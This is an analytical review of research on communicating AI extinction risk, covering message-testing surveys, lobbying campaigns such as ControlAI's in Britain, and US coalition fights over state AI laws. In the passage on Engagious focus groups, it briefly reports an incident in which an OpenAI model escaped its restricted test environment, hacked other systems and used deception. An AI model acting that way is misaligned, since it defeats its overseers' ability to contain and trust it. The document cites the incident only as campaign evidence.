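Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons to expect existential-risk messages to fail. They acknowledge that they inferred all three from research on other subjects and did not test them on AI. Some details of their results are relevant to these explanations but don't always support them.

According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people defend themselves by dismissing the reminder and holding more tightly to what they already believe. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might therefore attract attention and then lose it. But messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, and they outscored messages about inequality. Messages about children did well too, and people in focus groups often connected that theme with teenagers who had killed themselves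 after becoming attached to chatbots. The theory is also less secure than it once seemed, because Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of its classic findings.

People are sometimes willing to consider extinction when researchers raise it. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China, who considered preventing human extinction a priority that deserved far more resources. The American participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%. However, the participants had agreed to take part, whereas people scrolling through the news can skip a story about extinction.

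Another proposed reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. If a system's ability doubles every six months, it will be about a thousand times greater after five years, but many people would guess a much smaller number. They may then doubt that AI systems could improve themselves to a dangerous level within a few years. This could explain why detailed scenarios of rapid progress fail to convince people. It is less clear why it would affect responses to a single sentence about extinction that mentions no rate of growth. A researcher could test the explanation by measuring how well participants estimate compound growth and whether the better estimators respond more to the detailed scenarios.

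The remaining reason is the self-reference effect, in which people tend to remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Most people have had a job or know a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The overall ranking fits this explanation, but the ages of the strongest responders do not fit it very well. People aged 65 and over with adult children showed the most interest in messages about both jobs and children, although many of them must have retired. People without children ranked the children theme second.

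These people may have been thinking of their grandchildren or of society in general. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports an American study from October 2025 in which 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society. Participants were almost evenly split on whether they were concerned for themselves, and only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society, so people can evidently worry about a harm that doesn't threaten them personally. The three concerns they rated highest were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control.

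Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. They argue that viewers could imagine such a war because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. This is a reasonable defence of the self-reference explanation. But the film was also a long reminder of death, so its success is hard to reconcile with the idea that such reminders drive audiences away.

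Extinction might rank last because fewer people believe it will happen. If so, campaigners would need better evidence of the danger, and softer language would not help much. The ranking cannot distinguish people who disbelieve the claim from people who avoid it because they find it unbearable, since both would choose it as the least compelling.

### Why jobs came first in one test and lower in another

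Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring mobilisation. In a funding proposal on Manifund, it had planned to randomly assign people to eight conditions and measure real actions as well as intentions. In its preregistered trial of March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and reported how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored highest on the resulting index, at 100. Jobs scored 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

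By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is a high rate, but it combines everyone in the trial, so it does not show which harm produced the signatures. A large gap on an index can also come from a small gap in the number of people who would act, so a score of 14 does not mean that reading about extinction was one-seventh as effective as reading about the environment.

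The two tests agree that extinction is a poor subject for mobilising the public. They seem to disagree about jobs.

| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,063 Americans | 3,467 British adults |
| Task | Choose the most and least compelling of four messages | Read about AI harms, then report willingness to act |
| Environmental harms | Not included | 100 |
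| Jobs | First of six themes | 58 |
| Extinction | Last of six themes | 14 |

The results differ partly because the two tests covered different harms. The American test had no message about the environment, so jobs could rank first among its six themes even if an environmental message would have ranked far higher. In both tests, messages about jobs did much better than messages about extinction.

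The tasks also differed. When people choose between messages, they may pick the subject that worries them most, but someone can be very worried about losing a job and still see no reason to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues noticed that their focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of political action, because they considered it their own responsibility to retrain or make themselves hard to replace. By contrast, residents can ask the council to refuse permission for a data centre that would use their town's water. The ranking alone therefore doesn't show that concern about jobs will bring people to a public meeting.

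Nationality is a less convincing explanation, because the British also worry about jobs. Most Britons expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, according to Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*. Euronews (2026) reports that 68% of British students were concerned about job losses from AI. British workers may still expect more help from the state if they lose their jobs, which could make them less likely to act. Researchers could settle the question by giving the same texts and both tasks to people in both countries.

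Other evidence supports the environmental result, at least for views on policy. In a preregistered online experiment from 2025, the economist Abel Brodeur and colleagues found that negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message.

Social Change Lab also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The group had expected this and had called anger the most obvious ingredient of a social movement in Waging Nonviolence (2025). But people already inclined to act may also have been quicker to get angry. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes research in which outrage helped petitions spread but did not bring them more signatures. Participants' written comments about child safety became angrier in the week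 of a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, so a trial in another month might have produced a different ranking.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Critics often object that messages about existential risk draw attention away from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about catastrophic risks from AI. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ mainly in content.

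Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group.

| What participants rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
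| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

\* Statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The catastrophic headlines made AI seem more capable of existential harm. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harm, and in the first experiment they increased it. The best evidence that they distracted people from immediate harm is the fall of 0.42 points in May, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction and did not reappear in a larger experiment three weeks later. Whichever headlines they read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

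This is reassuring for campaigners who want to mention extinction alongside other harms, but the experiments tested only one kind of distraction. Critics also fear that legislators, journalists and funders, who have limited time and money, will neglect present harms. Survey respondents can rate two dangers as serious without having to choose between them. No group read about both kinds of harm together, so the results do not show whether adding extinction to a list of harms would strengthen or weaken the message.

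Hoes and Gilardi also help explain the low ranking of existential-risk messages. Participants rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones, but gave them about the same impact. This pattern fits better with people doubting the danger than with people mainly avoiding thoughts of death.

### Has worry about losing control of AI fallen?

If warnings of catastrophe work, public worry should have risen as scientists and executives made them. Trippenbach and colleagues say that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60%, but one advocate of AI regulation has written that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Both attribute their figures at least partly to the same 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that employs two of the four people who wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete*.

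Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release for that survey, reports that 60% of people were concerned about AI replacing relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. It does not list a halving of worry among the main findings. The omission is weak evidence against a halving, since a sharp fall in worry would not have suited a release announcing that concern about AI would soon become mainstream.

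Two 2023 surveys by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found different levels of concern about humans losing control of AI, possibly because they asked different questions. *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which let respondents say they were worried about any number of risks, found that more than half were worried about this one in nearly all of nine countries. *Public Attitudes to Data and AI*, a British survey, asked for the three greatest risks, and only 34% of respondents included it.

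Poll results also depend on which answers count as concern. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) found that 69% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans, and 41% were very or extremely concerned. Someone who compared the broader measure from one year with the narrower measure from another would see a large drop in concern even if nobody had changed their mind.

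The evidence that worry has held steady is not very strong either, because it compares surveys with different countries and questions. Repeating the same question gives better evidence. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that the share of British adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. The question covers all risks, so worry about losing control could have changed differently. Together with the 2026 polls in which most Americans feared that AI would act on its own to harm people, this result makes it unlikely that worry has halved. It does not show that warnings of extinction have increased worry.

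Far fewer people name AI as a threat when a survey leaves them to think of it themselves. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) found a sudden rise in the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival, in the year that leading scientists signed the statement on extinction. But when Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to list, unprompted, the three most likely causes of extinction, only about 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons.

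Agreement with the same message can vary by audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares responses to the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with it, but in 2024 about 40% of a sample of Harvard undergraduates did. Among 89 people who attended a Harvard event on AI risk, 93% agreed beforehand and 96% afterwards. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%, so the event may have strengthened existing beliefs. These results do not show whether the event would persuade people who did not want to attend.

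### Stories about one victim

Campaigners can also describe the same harm in different ways. Tabi Ward and colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other described the scale of the problem with statistics. Both versions increased concern, but the stories about a victim increased it more. Readers also found the victim stories more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that this explained the difference.

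The most compelling story, and the only one set in a hypothetical future, described a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. Vivid detail may therefore help people take an unfamiliar danger seriously. However, the researchers did not vary vividness separately from the presence of a victim, and they measured concern rather than action. There are doubts about whether identifiable victims increase donations, so these stories might not increase donations or signatures.

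The failed message about an AI therapist was also a small story, so storytelling does not always help. A reader who spends a few minutes with a character may react differently from one who sees a single sentence among three competing messages. Telling a story about one victim, like naming a culprit, makes a message more specific without making it more unified.

### From present harms to a real incident

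The research firm Engagious tested a longer message that combined several harms. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a script as they listen to it.

The script began with present problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It moved on to emerging problems, then to the possibility that people could use AI to cause a catastrophe or seize control, or that AI could threaten humanity on its own. It ended with six policies, including government testing, reports of dangerous incidents, a way to switch systems off in a crisis, and more local say over data centres.

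In the first round, the script cited Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to support its warnings of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its restricted test environment, hacked other systems and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed the later dangers as scaremongering.

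This supports the idea that disbelief is a large part of the problem with existential-risk messages. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which gave people something familiar to compare it with. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that AI is dehumanising. Different discussions, and two or three weeks of further news about AI, could also have affected the second round. There was no control group, so the incident may have had less effect than Engagious says.

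Engagious also tested the script in only one order, beginning with present harms and building up to catastrophe, as it had planned from the start. The groups provide evidence that people can accept this order, but not that it works better than opening with the incident. Participants also heard an optimistic script about AI and found it weak, but a campaign would probably face more persuasive opposing messages.

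The reactions to the six policies may be more useful to campaigners. In the first round, participants supported the policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but were more receptive to specific measures. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. These participants may have found several concrete demands easier to accept than a single broad one.

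### One goal for different harms

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about separate harms will lead to support for general safeguards, much as worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as "the environment". For example, independent audits introduced after a chatbot harmed a child might later help catch a more dangerous system. They accept that this could fail, and that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. Their ranking did not test the idea, because it treated each message separately.

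An international experiment provides some indirect support. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between paired proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Before each set of choices, participants read a balanced account of the benefits and risks.

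People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, and this preference was about equally strong for AI in policing, warfare and the workplace. Their views on who should be in charge varied more between these uses. They preferred governments to companies in policing and warfare but had no clear preference in the workplace, and their preference for international rules was strongest for warfare.

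A campaigner could therefore ask for safety on behalf of people with very different worries, but might lose some of them by insisting that one institution handle everything. The experiment did not test such a message. Each person judged all three uses of AI, which may have encouraged similar answers, and no one was told that the risks had a common cause. Researchers could use the two-by-two design to test whether telling people this adds support.

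## Presenting AI risk to legislators and holding a coalition together

Unlike a survey respondent, a legislator may question a speaker about AI for 45 minutes before deciding whether to support a statement, and then has to defend that decision to voters and colleagues. A message's survey ranking may therefore not predict how well it works in a legislator's office.

### What gets a legislator's attention

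In late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, two political scientists and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices to test several messages (Schiff and Schiff, 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). Each office received one of six versions, chosen at random. The emails told a story, offered expert information, or only described the think tank, and each stressed either technological competition or ethics. The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar.

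Stories increased engagement by 34% over the plain description, and expert information by 28%. Schiff and Schiff concluded that the two worked equally well. These are relative increases, so if 10% of offices had responded to the plain description, about 13% would have responded to a story.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes two of the stories used in the experiment, one about growing competition between the United States and China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Legislators of both parties engaged with ethics as much as with competition, so a campaigner evidently doesn't need to invoke a foreign rival to get a legislator's attention. However, the experiment did not compare presenting one danger with presenting several, and an aide's click on a link doesn't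 show support for a policy.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of legislators' views on AI policy from late 2021 and early 2022. In it, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed more about particular uses. For example, 51% of Democrats but 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits. Only 129 legislators replied, about 2% of those invited, so these figures are rough.

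The researchers also studied how three states passed laws on AI.

| Law | Main problem in the debate | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, predicting risk before trial | Racial bias, then secrecy | Open the system to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, hiring | Secrecy and privacy | Tell applicants and get their consent | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois 2021, hiring | Racial bias | Report applicants' race | Some Republicans against |
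| Colorado 2021, insurance prices | Racial discrimination | Companies test their own systems and report | Along party lines |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several social and ethical risks | Pause purchases by police and schools | Republicans divided |

The Idaho bill originally required proof that the systems were free of bias. When opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, its Republican sponsor said that the public at least needed to "see inside the black box", and the legislature dropped the requirement. The American Bail Coalition, an unusual ally, also supported the bill. Its members sell bail insurance and would lose business if courts used software to release more people before trial.

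Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators cooperate more easily when a problem seems new or loosely defined than when it belongs to an existing party dispute. This is a reason to avoid some lists of harms, because each item can bring its own political dispute. But the bills they studied differed in their requirements and witnesses as well as in the problems they addressed. Six academics supported Colorado's facial recognition bill, while none testified on insurance. They also studied only bills that passed. They warn that agreement on a vague problem may collapse when legislators have to choose a remedy.

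### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI, a group campaigning to prevent the development of superintelligence, has been much blunter with legislators. From late 2024, its staff met British parliamentarians and asked them to support a short statement. In it, ControlAI cites Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads on the risk of extinction, and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It also praises specialised AI for helping science and medicine, and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

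Staffers and MPs who saw an early version of the statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez, who led the briefings, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the statement by February 2026. lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, counted 125 by 5 May, including 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Fortune (2026) still put the number at more than 125 in late July, so recruitment may have slowed.

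This is good evidence that the prediction was wrong. An explicit extinction message can persuade legislators in several parties to support a campaign publicly, even though similar messages do poorly when members of the public rank them. A campaign's own account can also reveal objections that a survey would miss. For example, one parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

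The account can't show that the extinction message worked better than another would have. ControlAI has no comparison group of parliamentarians who heard about fraud, unsafe chatbots and cyberattacks in equally good meetings. Those who accepted an invitation may have been more interested in AI than those who ignored it. García Martínez acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development made parliamentarians more receptive, so present harms may have helped persuade them of a future one.

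The messenger probably mattered too. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, advises against opening with the bare claim that AI could cause extinction. She preferred to show parliamentarians the list of scientists and executives who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, then explain why they were worried. Executives' warnings did not convince conservatives in the Engagious focus groups, but those participants could not question the person presenting the warnings.

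The first ten supporters were the hardest to find. Once there were 40 or 50, they began introducing ControlAI to their colleagues, which helped to produce more signatures. The 125 signatures are therefore not all independent judgements of the message.

lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. ControlAI gained about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three staff members working on the briefings. The climate campaign Zero Hour gained about 45 a year, and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, gained 87 in its first year. This makes ControlAI's recruitment look impressive, but the campaigns had different subjects, asked for different commitments and took place in different decades. The comparison is better evidence about the whole operation than about its message.

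ControlAI could test the message by randomly choosing which of two versions each parliamentarian hears. About 48.5% of parliamentarians who did not already support the statement signed it after a meeting. With 160 meetings split evenly between two versions and success rates near 50%, the margin of error for the difference would be:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/80 + 1/80)) ≈ 0.155

A difference of less than about 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the test could detect only a very large advantage for one version. ControlAI would also have to prevent colleagues from comparing what they were told, which would be difficult in a parliament.

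Signing the statement is still far from passing a law. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, eleven MPs from three parties backed an amendment that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI models in an emergency, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, another campaign in the comparison, asked MPs for a smaller commitment but helped bring about the Climate Change Act of 2008.

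ControlAI has since taken its approach abroad. Andrea (2026) says in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that the approach led to hearings in the Canadian parliament, and that the group had briefed more than 90 American congressional offices by March 2026. The number of briefings measures ControlAI's access, not how many offices changed their position.

### Dividing a risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence

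The Federation of American Scientists takes nearly the opposite approach in its 2026 briefing book, which accompanies a wider report produced with the Future of Life Institute. The institute also organised the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, so one organisation can evidently support both approaches.

The briefing book describes AI risk as dependent on context. The same model may be safe in one organisation and dangerous in another, because the outcome depends on staff, data, procedures and equipment as well as the software. The book also says policymakers are likely to disagree about whether AI is mostly hype, a powerful but ordinary technology, or a step towards superintelligence. It recommends measures that make sense under all of these views, such as better testing and incident reports.

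They analyse a particular risk by dividing it into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and use cyberattacks as an example. The table applies this scheme to an attack on a hospital.

| Part of the risk | What a policymaker asks | Hospital attack | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might act, why and with what ability? | A criminal gang uses AI to find software flaws and write convincing emails | Limit access to the most dangerous capabilities |
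| Vulnerability | Where could the system fail? | The hospital runs old software and has hurried staff | Update the software and train the staff |
| Consequence | What happens if it fails? | Doctors cancel operations and nearby hospitals become overcrowded | Keep backups and plan for emergencies |

Risk analysts often multiply the three parts. Suppose that gangs attack a region's hospitals 20 times a year, 10% of attacks succeed, and each success costs £2 million. The expected annual cost is:

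20 × 0.10 × £2 million = £4 million

If AI doubles the number of attacks and raises the success rate to 15%, the cost becomes 40 × 0.15 × £2 million, or £12 million. Halving the number of attacks, the success rate or the cost of each successful attack would reduce the total to £6 million. A health minister who can do nothing about the gang can still pay for backups, and so can answer the parliamentarian's question.

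The calculation is less useful for human extinction, because nobody can estimate its probability from past cases and the loss is too large to treat like damage that can be repaired. The word "threat" also suggests a human attacker, although the briefing book counts an AI system itself as a possible actor. But a legislator who works through the whole scheme may end up with a long list of sensible measures and not know which one to fight for.

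### One danger, separate harms or a common demand

Some campaigners would lead with the most serious danger, that AI could cause human extinction. They argue that a law that only makes chatbots safer for children will not prevent this, and that a campaign that avoids the subject may never get the law it needs. They can also give every audience the same message. García Martínez reports that British parliamentarians' party affected meetings less than their personal background did, which fits the finding that general AI risks divide American legislators less than familiar party issues do. The main weakness is that few voters make extinction a priority, so a legislator who ignores the warning is unlikely to lose an election over it.

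Others would lead with separate harms that people can already see. Parents, artists and people who live near a data centre have their own reasons to contact a legislator, and each group can ask for something specific. Legislators can respond to these requests without first deciding whether superintelligence is possible. Trippenbach and colleagues are among those who worry that focusing on separate harms will lead to narrow laws, such as age limits for chatbots.

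Campaigners who are less worried that focusing on one danger will produce a narrow law can point to Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023. Molly Russell died in 2017, aged 14, after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm online, and her father became a prominent campaigner for regulation. The resulting law covers far more than self-harm, including terrorism and fraud. Ministers can add to its list of priority offences, and the regulator, Ofcom, can update its codes of practice, without a new act.

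The Online Safety Act is an example of a law that can be extended, but the government had begun planning internet safety legislation before the Russell family's story became widely known, and its 2019 proposals already covered many harms. In 2022 ministers kept stronger protections for children but dropped planned duties on material that was legal but harmful to adults, so sympathy for children did not extend to everything campaigners wanted to regulate. Ofcom has said that the act covers some AI chatbots, but it does not require companies to test whether a new model could escape human control. The act therefore suggests that lawmakers can extend a law to similar harms, but it gives much less evidence about whether a law on chatbots would lead to one on superintelligence.

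Linked framing is a compromise between these approaches. A campaigner could argue that companies release powerful systems without adequate outside checks, and that this puts children, hospitals and eventually everyone at risk. A parent and a biosecurity expert could then both support independent audits. But the link has to be accurate. Audits for dangerous capabilities would not lower an electricity bill or pay an illustrator whose work a company used without permission. People may also leave the coalition once they get what they wanted.

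### The coalition against a ban on state AI laws

In the July 2025 vote on state AI laws, people with separate concerns united behind one demand. Republicans in Congress had tried to use a budget bill to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing many of their AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* recounts the campaign by its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, who objected that states would have to stop enforcing these laws to receive money from a $42 billion broadband programme.

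StateScoop reports that more than 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, warned that the proposed ban on state AI enforcement would remove protections against harms ranging from deepfake scams to algorithmic discrimination. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had other reasons, and her article *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* presented the ban's defeat as a victory for children, creators and conservatives.

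These opponents did not need to agree on which harm was worst, or even on what a good AI law would contain. A governor who wanted to protect musicians and a legislator who worried about discrimination could both defend their states' right to act. The coalition preserved states' power to regulate dangerous models as well as scams, even though extinction was not the main subject of its objections.

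Senators agreed less strongly than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Blackburn had accepted a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter, that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted certain laws. The deal collapsed during the final round of voting. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that even Cruz then voted to remove the ban. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep it, opposed the wider budget bill. Uniting people against a proposal is also easier than getting them to write an alternative together.

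President Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that it considered too burdensome. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that the proposal also promised to protect children, limit electricity costs and respect intellectual property. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former official, called the proposal an attempt to "build a larger tent". Blackburn welcomed it as a roadmap, while the Democratic representative Josh Gottheimer objected that it did not hold AI companies accountable.

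The proposal worked rather like a wedge strategy, whether or not the White House intended it to. If parents get a child safety law and artists get protection for their work, both have less reason to defend a state's power to regulate how companies build AI. An opponent can split a coalition based on separate harms by satisfying its members one at a time. A shared demand for outside testing would make this harder, if members cared about testing for its own sake.

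In June two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a different bargain, with safety plans and independent audits for the largest AI developers in return for a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), they defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, through weapons, cyberattacks or AI acting without meaningful human oversight. The draft also included research on jobs and tougher penalties for fraud, so catastrophic risk was a major concern but not the only one.

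The November 2026 midterms then gave Democrats control of both houses. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan now wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. At a debate on 1 December, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia proposed leaving child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and catastrophic risks to the federal government. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that an industry representative at the same event wanted one national standard. Fiefia's proposal could satisfy many members of the 2025 coalition, but it would separate the people working on present harms from those working on extinction risk.

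### A global ban and a local permit

The October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence drew support from people with even less in common than the senators, including Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Like the opponents of the ban on state laws, they could support it without agreeing on which harm mattered most.

The statement's signers did not have to decide who would enforce the prohibition, what counts as superintelligence, or what to do if another country refused. None of the declarations that governments signed in autumn 2026 asked for a prohibition. The statement is therefore good evidence that a simple demand can attract a broad group of signers, but weaker evidence that the group would stay together through negotiations over a law.

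Opponents of data centres usually make a much smaller demand than a ban on superintelligence, which no single board could impose. They ask local officials to refuse a permit for a particular building, and a county board can vote on that within weeks. They object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills. In May 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities.

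National politicians have responded to this anger. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that AI companies signed voluntary pledges in March to build their own power plants, and that the White House wanted local authorities to keep their say over where data centres go. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll at the November midterms said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The poll asked about AI and data centres together, so the result cannot show how many voters were thinking about AI itself.

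These campaigns are of limited use to people who fear superintelligence. A company that loses a permit in one county can build in another, and one that pays for its own electricity may satisfy the neighbours without making its models safer. The British amendment on emergency shutdowns connects data centres to catastrophic risk more directly, but someone who opposes a data centre because of its noise may have no view on when the government should be able to shut it down.

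### When unlikely allies help

Research on lobbying suggests that a varied coalition is only sometimes an advantage. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied 122 coalitions that lobbied on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain. Coalitions representing more varied interests were more likely to get the policies they wanted when an issue attracted a lot of lobbying, but less likely when it attracted less.

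Junk's explanation is that politicians worry more about a backlash when many groups are watching, so they value signs of broad support. Competition also gives coalition members a reason to settle their differences. On a quiet issue, unlikely partners still have to spend time agreeing on a position and explaining themselves to their supporters, but their diversity helps them less.

AI regulation in general now attracts plenty of lobbying. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to late 2025. An alliance of parents, unions and security experts may therefore be worth the effort for a major AI bill, but a small group of specialists might do better on an obscure rule about how auditors keep their records.

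The kind of variety in a coalition matters too. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined comments that groups jointly submitted on nearly 350 proposed rules from American federal agencies. The agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions with many types of organisation, but not from bipartisan coalitions or those dominated by business. Pairing a famous Republican with a famous Democrat may impress legislators more than it impresses the agency officials who later write the detailed rules.

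Neither researcher randomly assigned groups to coalitions, so the results may partly reflect skilled lobbyists who both recruit unusual partners and choose fights they can win. A diverse coalition can also present a single message. The opponents of the ban on state laws made one demand despite their many concerns, and even a coalition of similar organisations can publish a list of 30 demands.

### Naming China as the adversary

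A campaigner who wants to present AI risk as a fight against a single human adversary could choose China. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, lists geopolitics, economics and ethics as the three most prominent ways of presenting AI in American policy debates. The geopolitical framing gives legislators a familiar opponent and a reason to act quickly.

Citing the threat from China is a particularly effective way to argue for limiting what China can buy. In November 2026, after reports that a suspected Chinese intelligence asset had been close to the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, members of both parties pressed for stricter controls on chip exports. Such controls slow a competitor and impose few direct costs on most American voters. Fear of China can also build support for rules that protect AI models from theft.

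Fear of losing the AI race to China can also weaken support for restraint at home. After a proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz named China among those who "hated the moratorium". When the White House proposed overriding state laws in March 2026, its adviser David Sacks said that a patchwork of state rules could "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". Their argument depends on the main danger being China overtaking the United States, in which case a six-month delay for safety tests gives China six months to catch up. If the main danger is losing control of AI, the same delay could make everyone safer, including the Chinese.

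An agreement could change this calculation. If both countries delayed by six months and each could check that the other had, neither would fall behind. But legislators who have heard that China cannot be trusted have reason to doubt that it would comply, and Ghosn and Bayram's experiment on Iran suggests that some voters would also object to the agreement.

The argument about rivalry with China does not always defeat regulation. Cruz's ban failed in the Senate, partly because Republican governors and attorneys general wanted to keep their own laws. Naming China probably does the least harm to a proposal for quick safety tests and the most to a proposal for an American pause that China is free to ignore.
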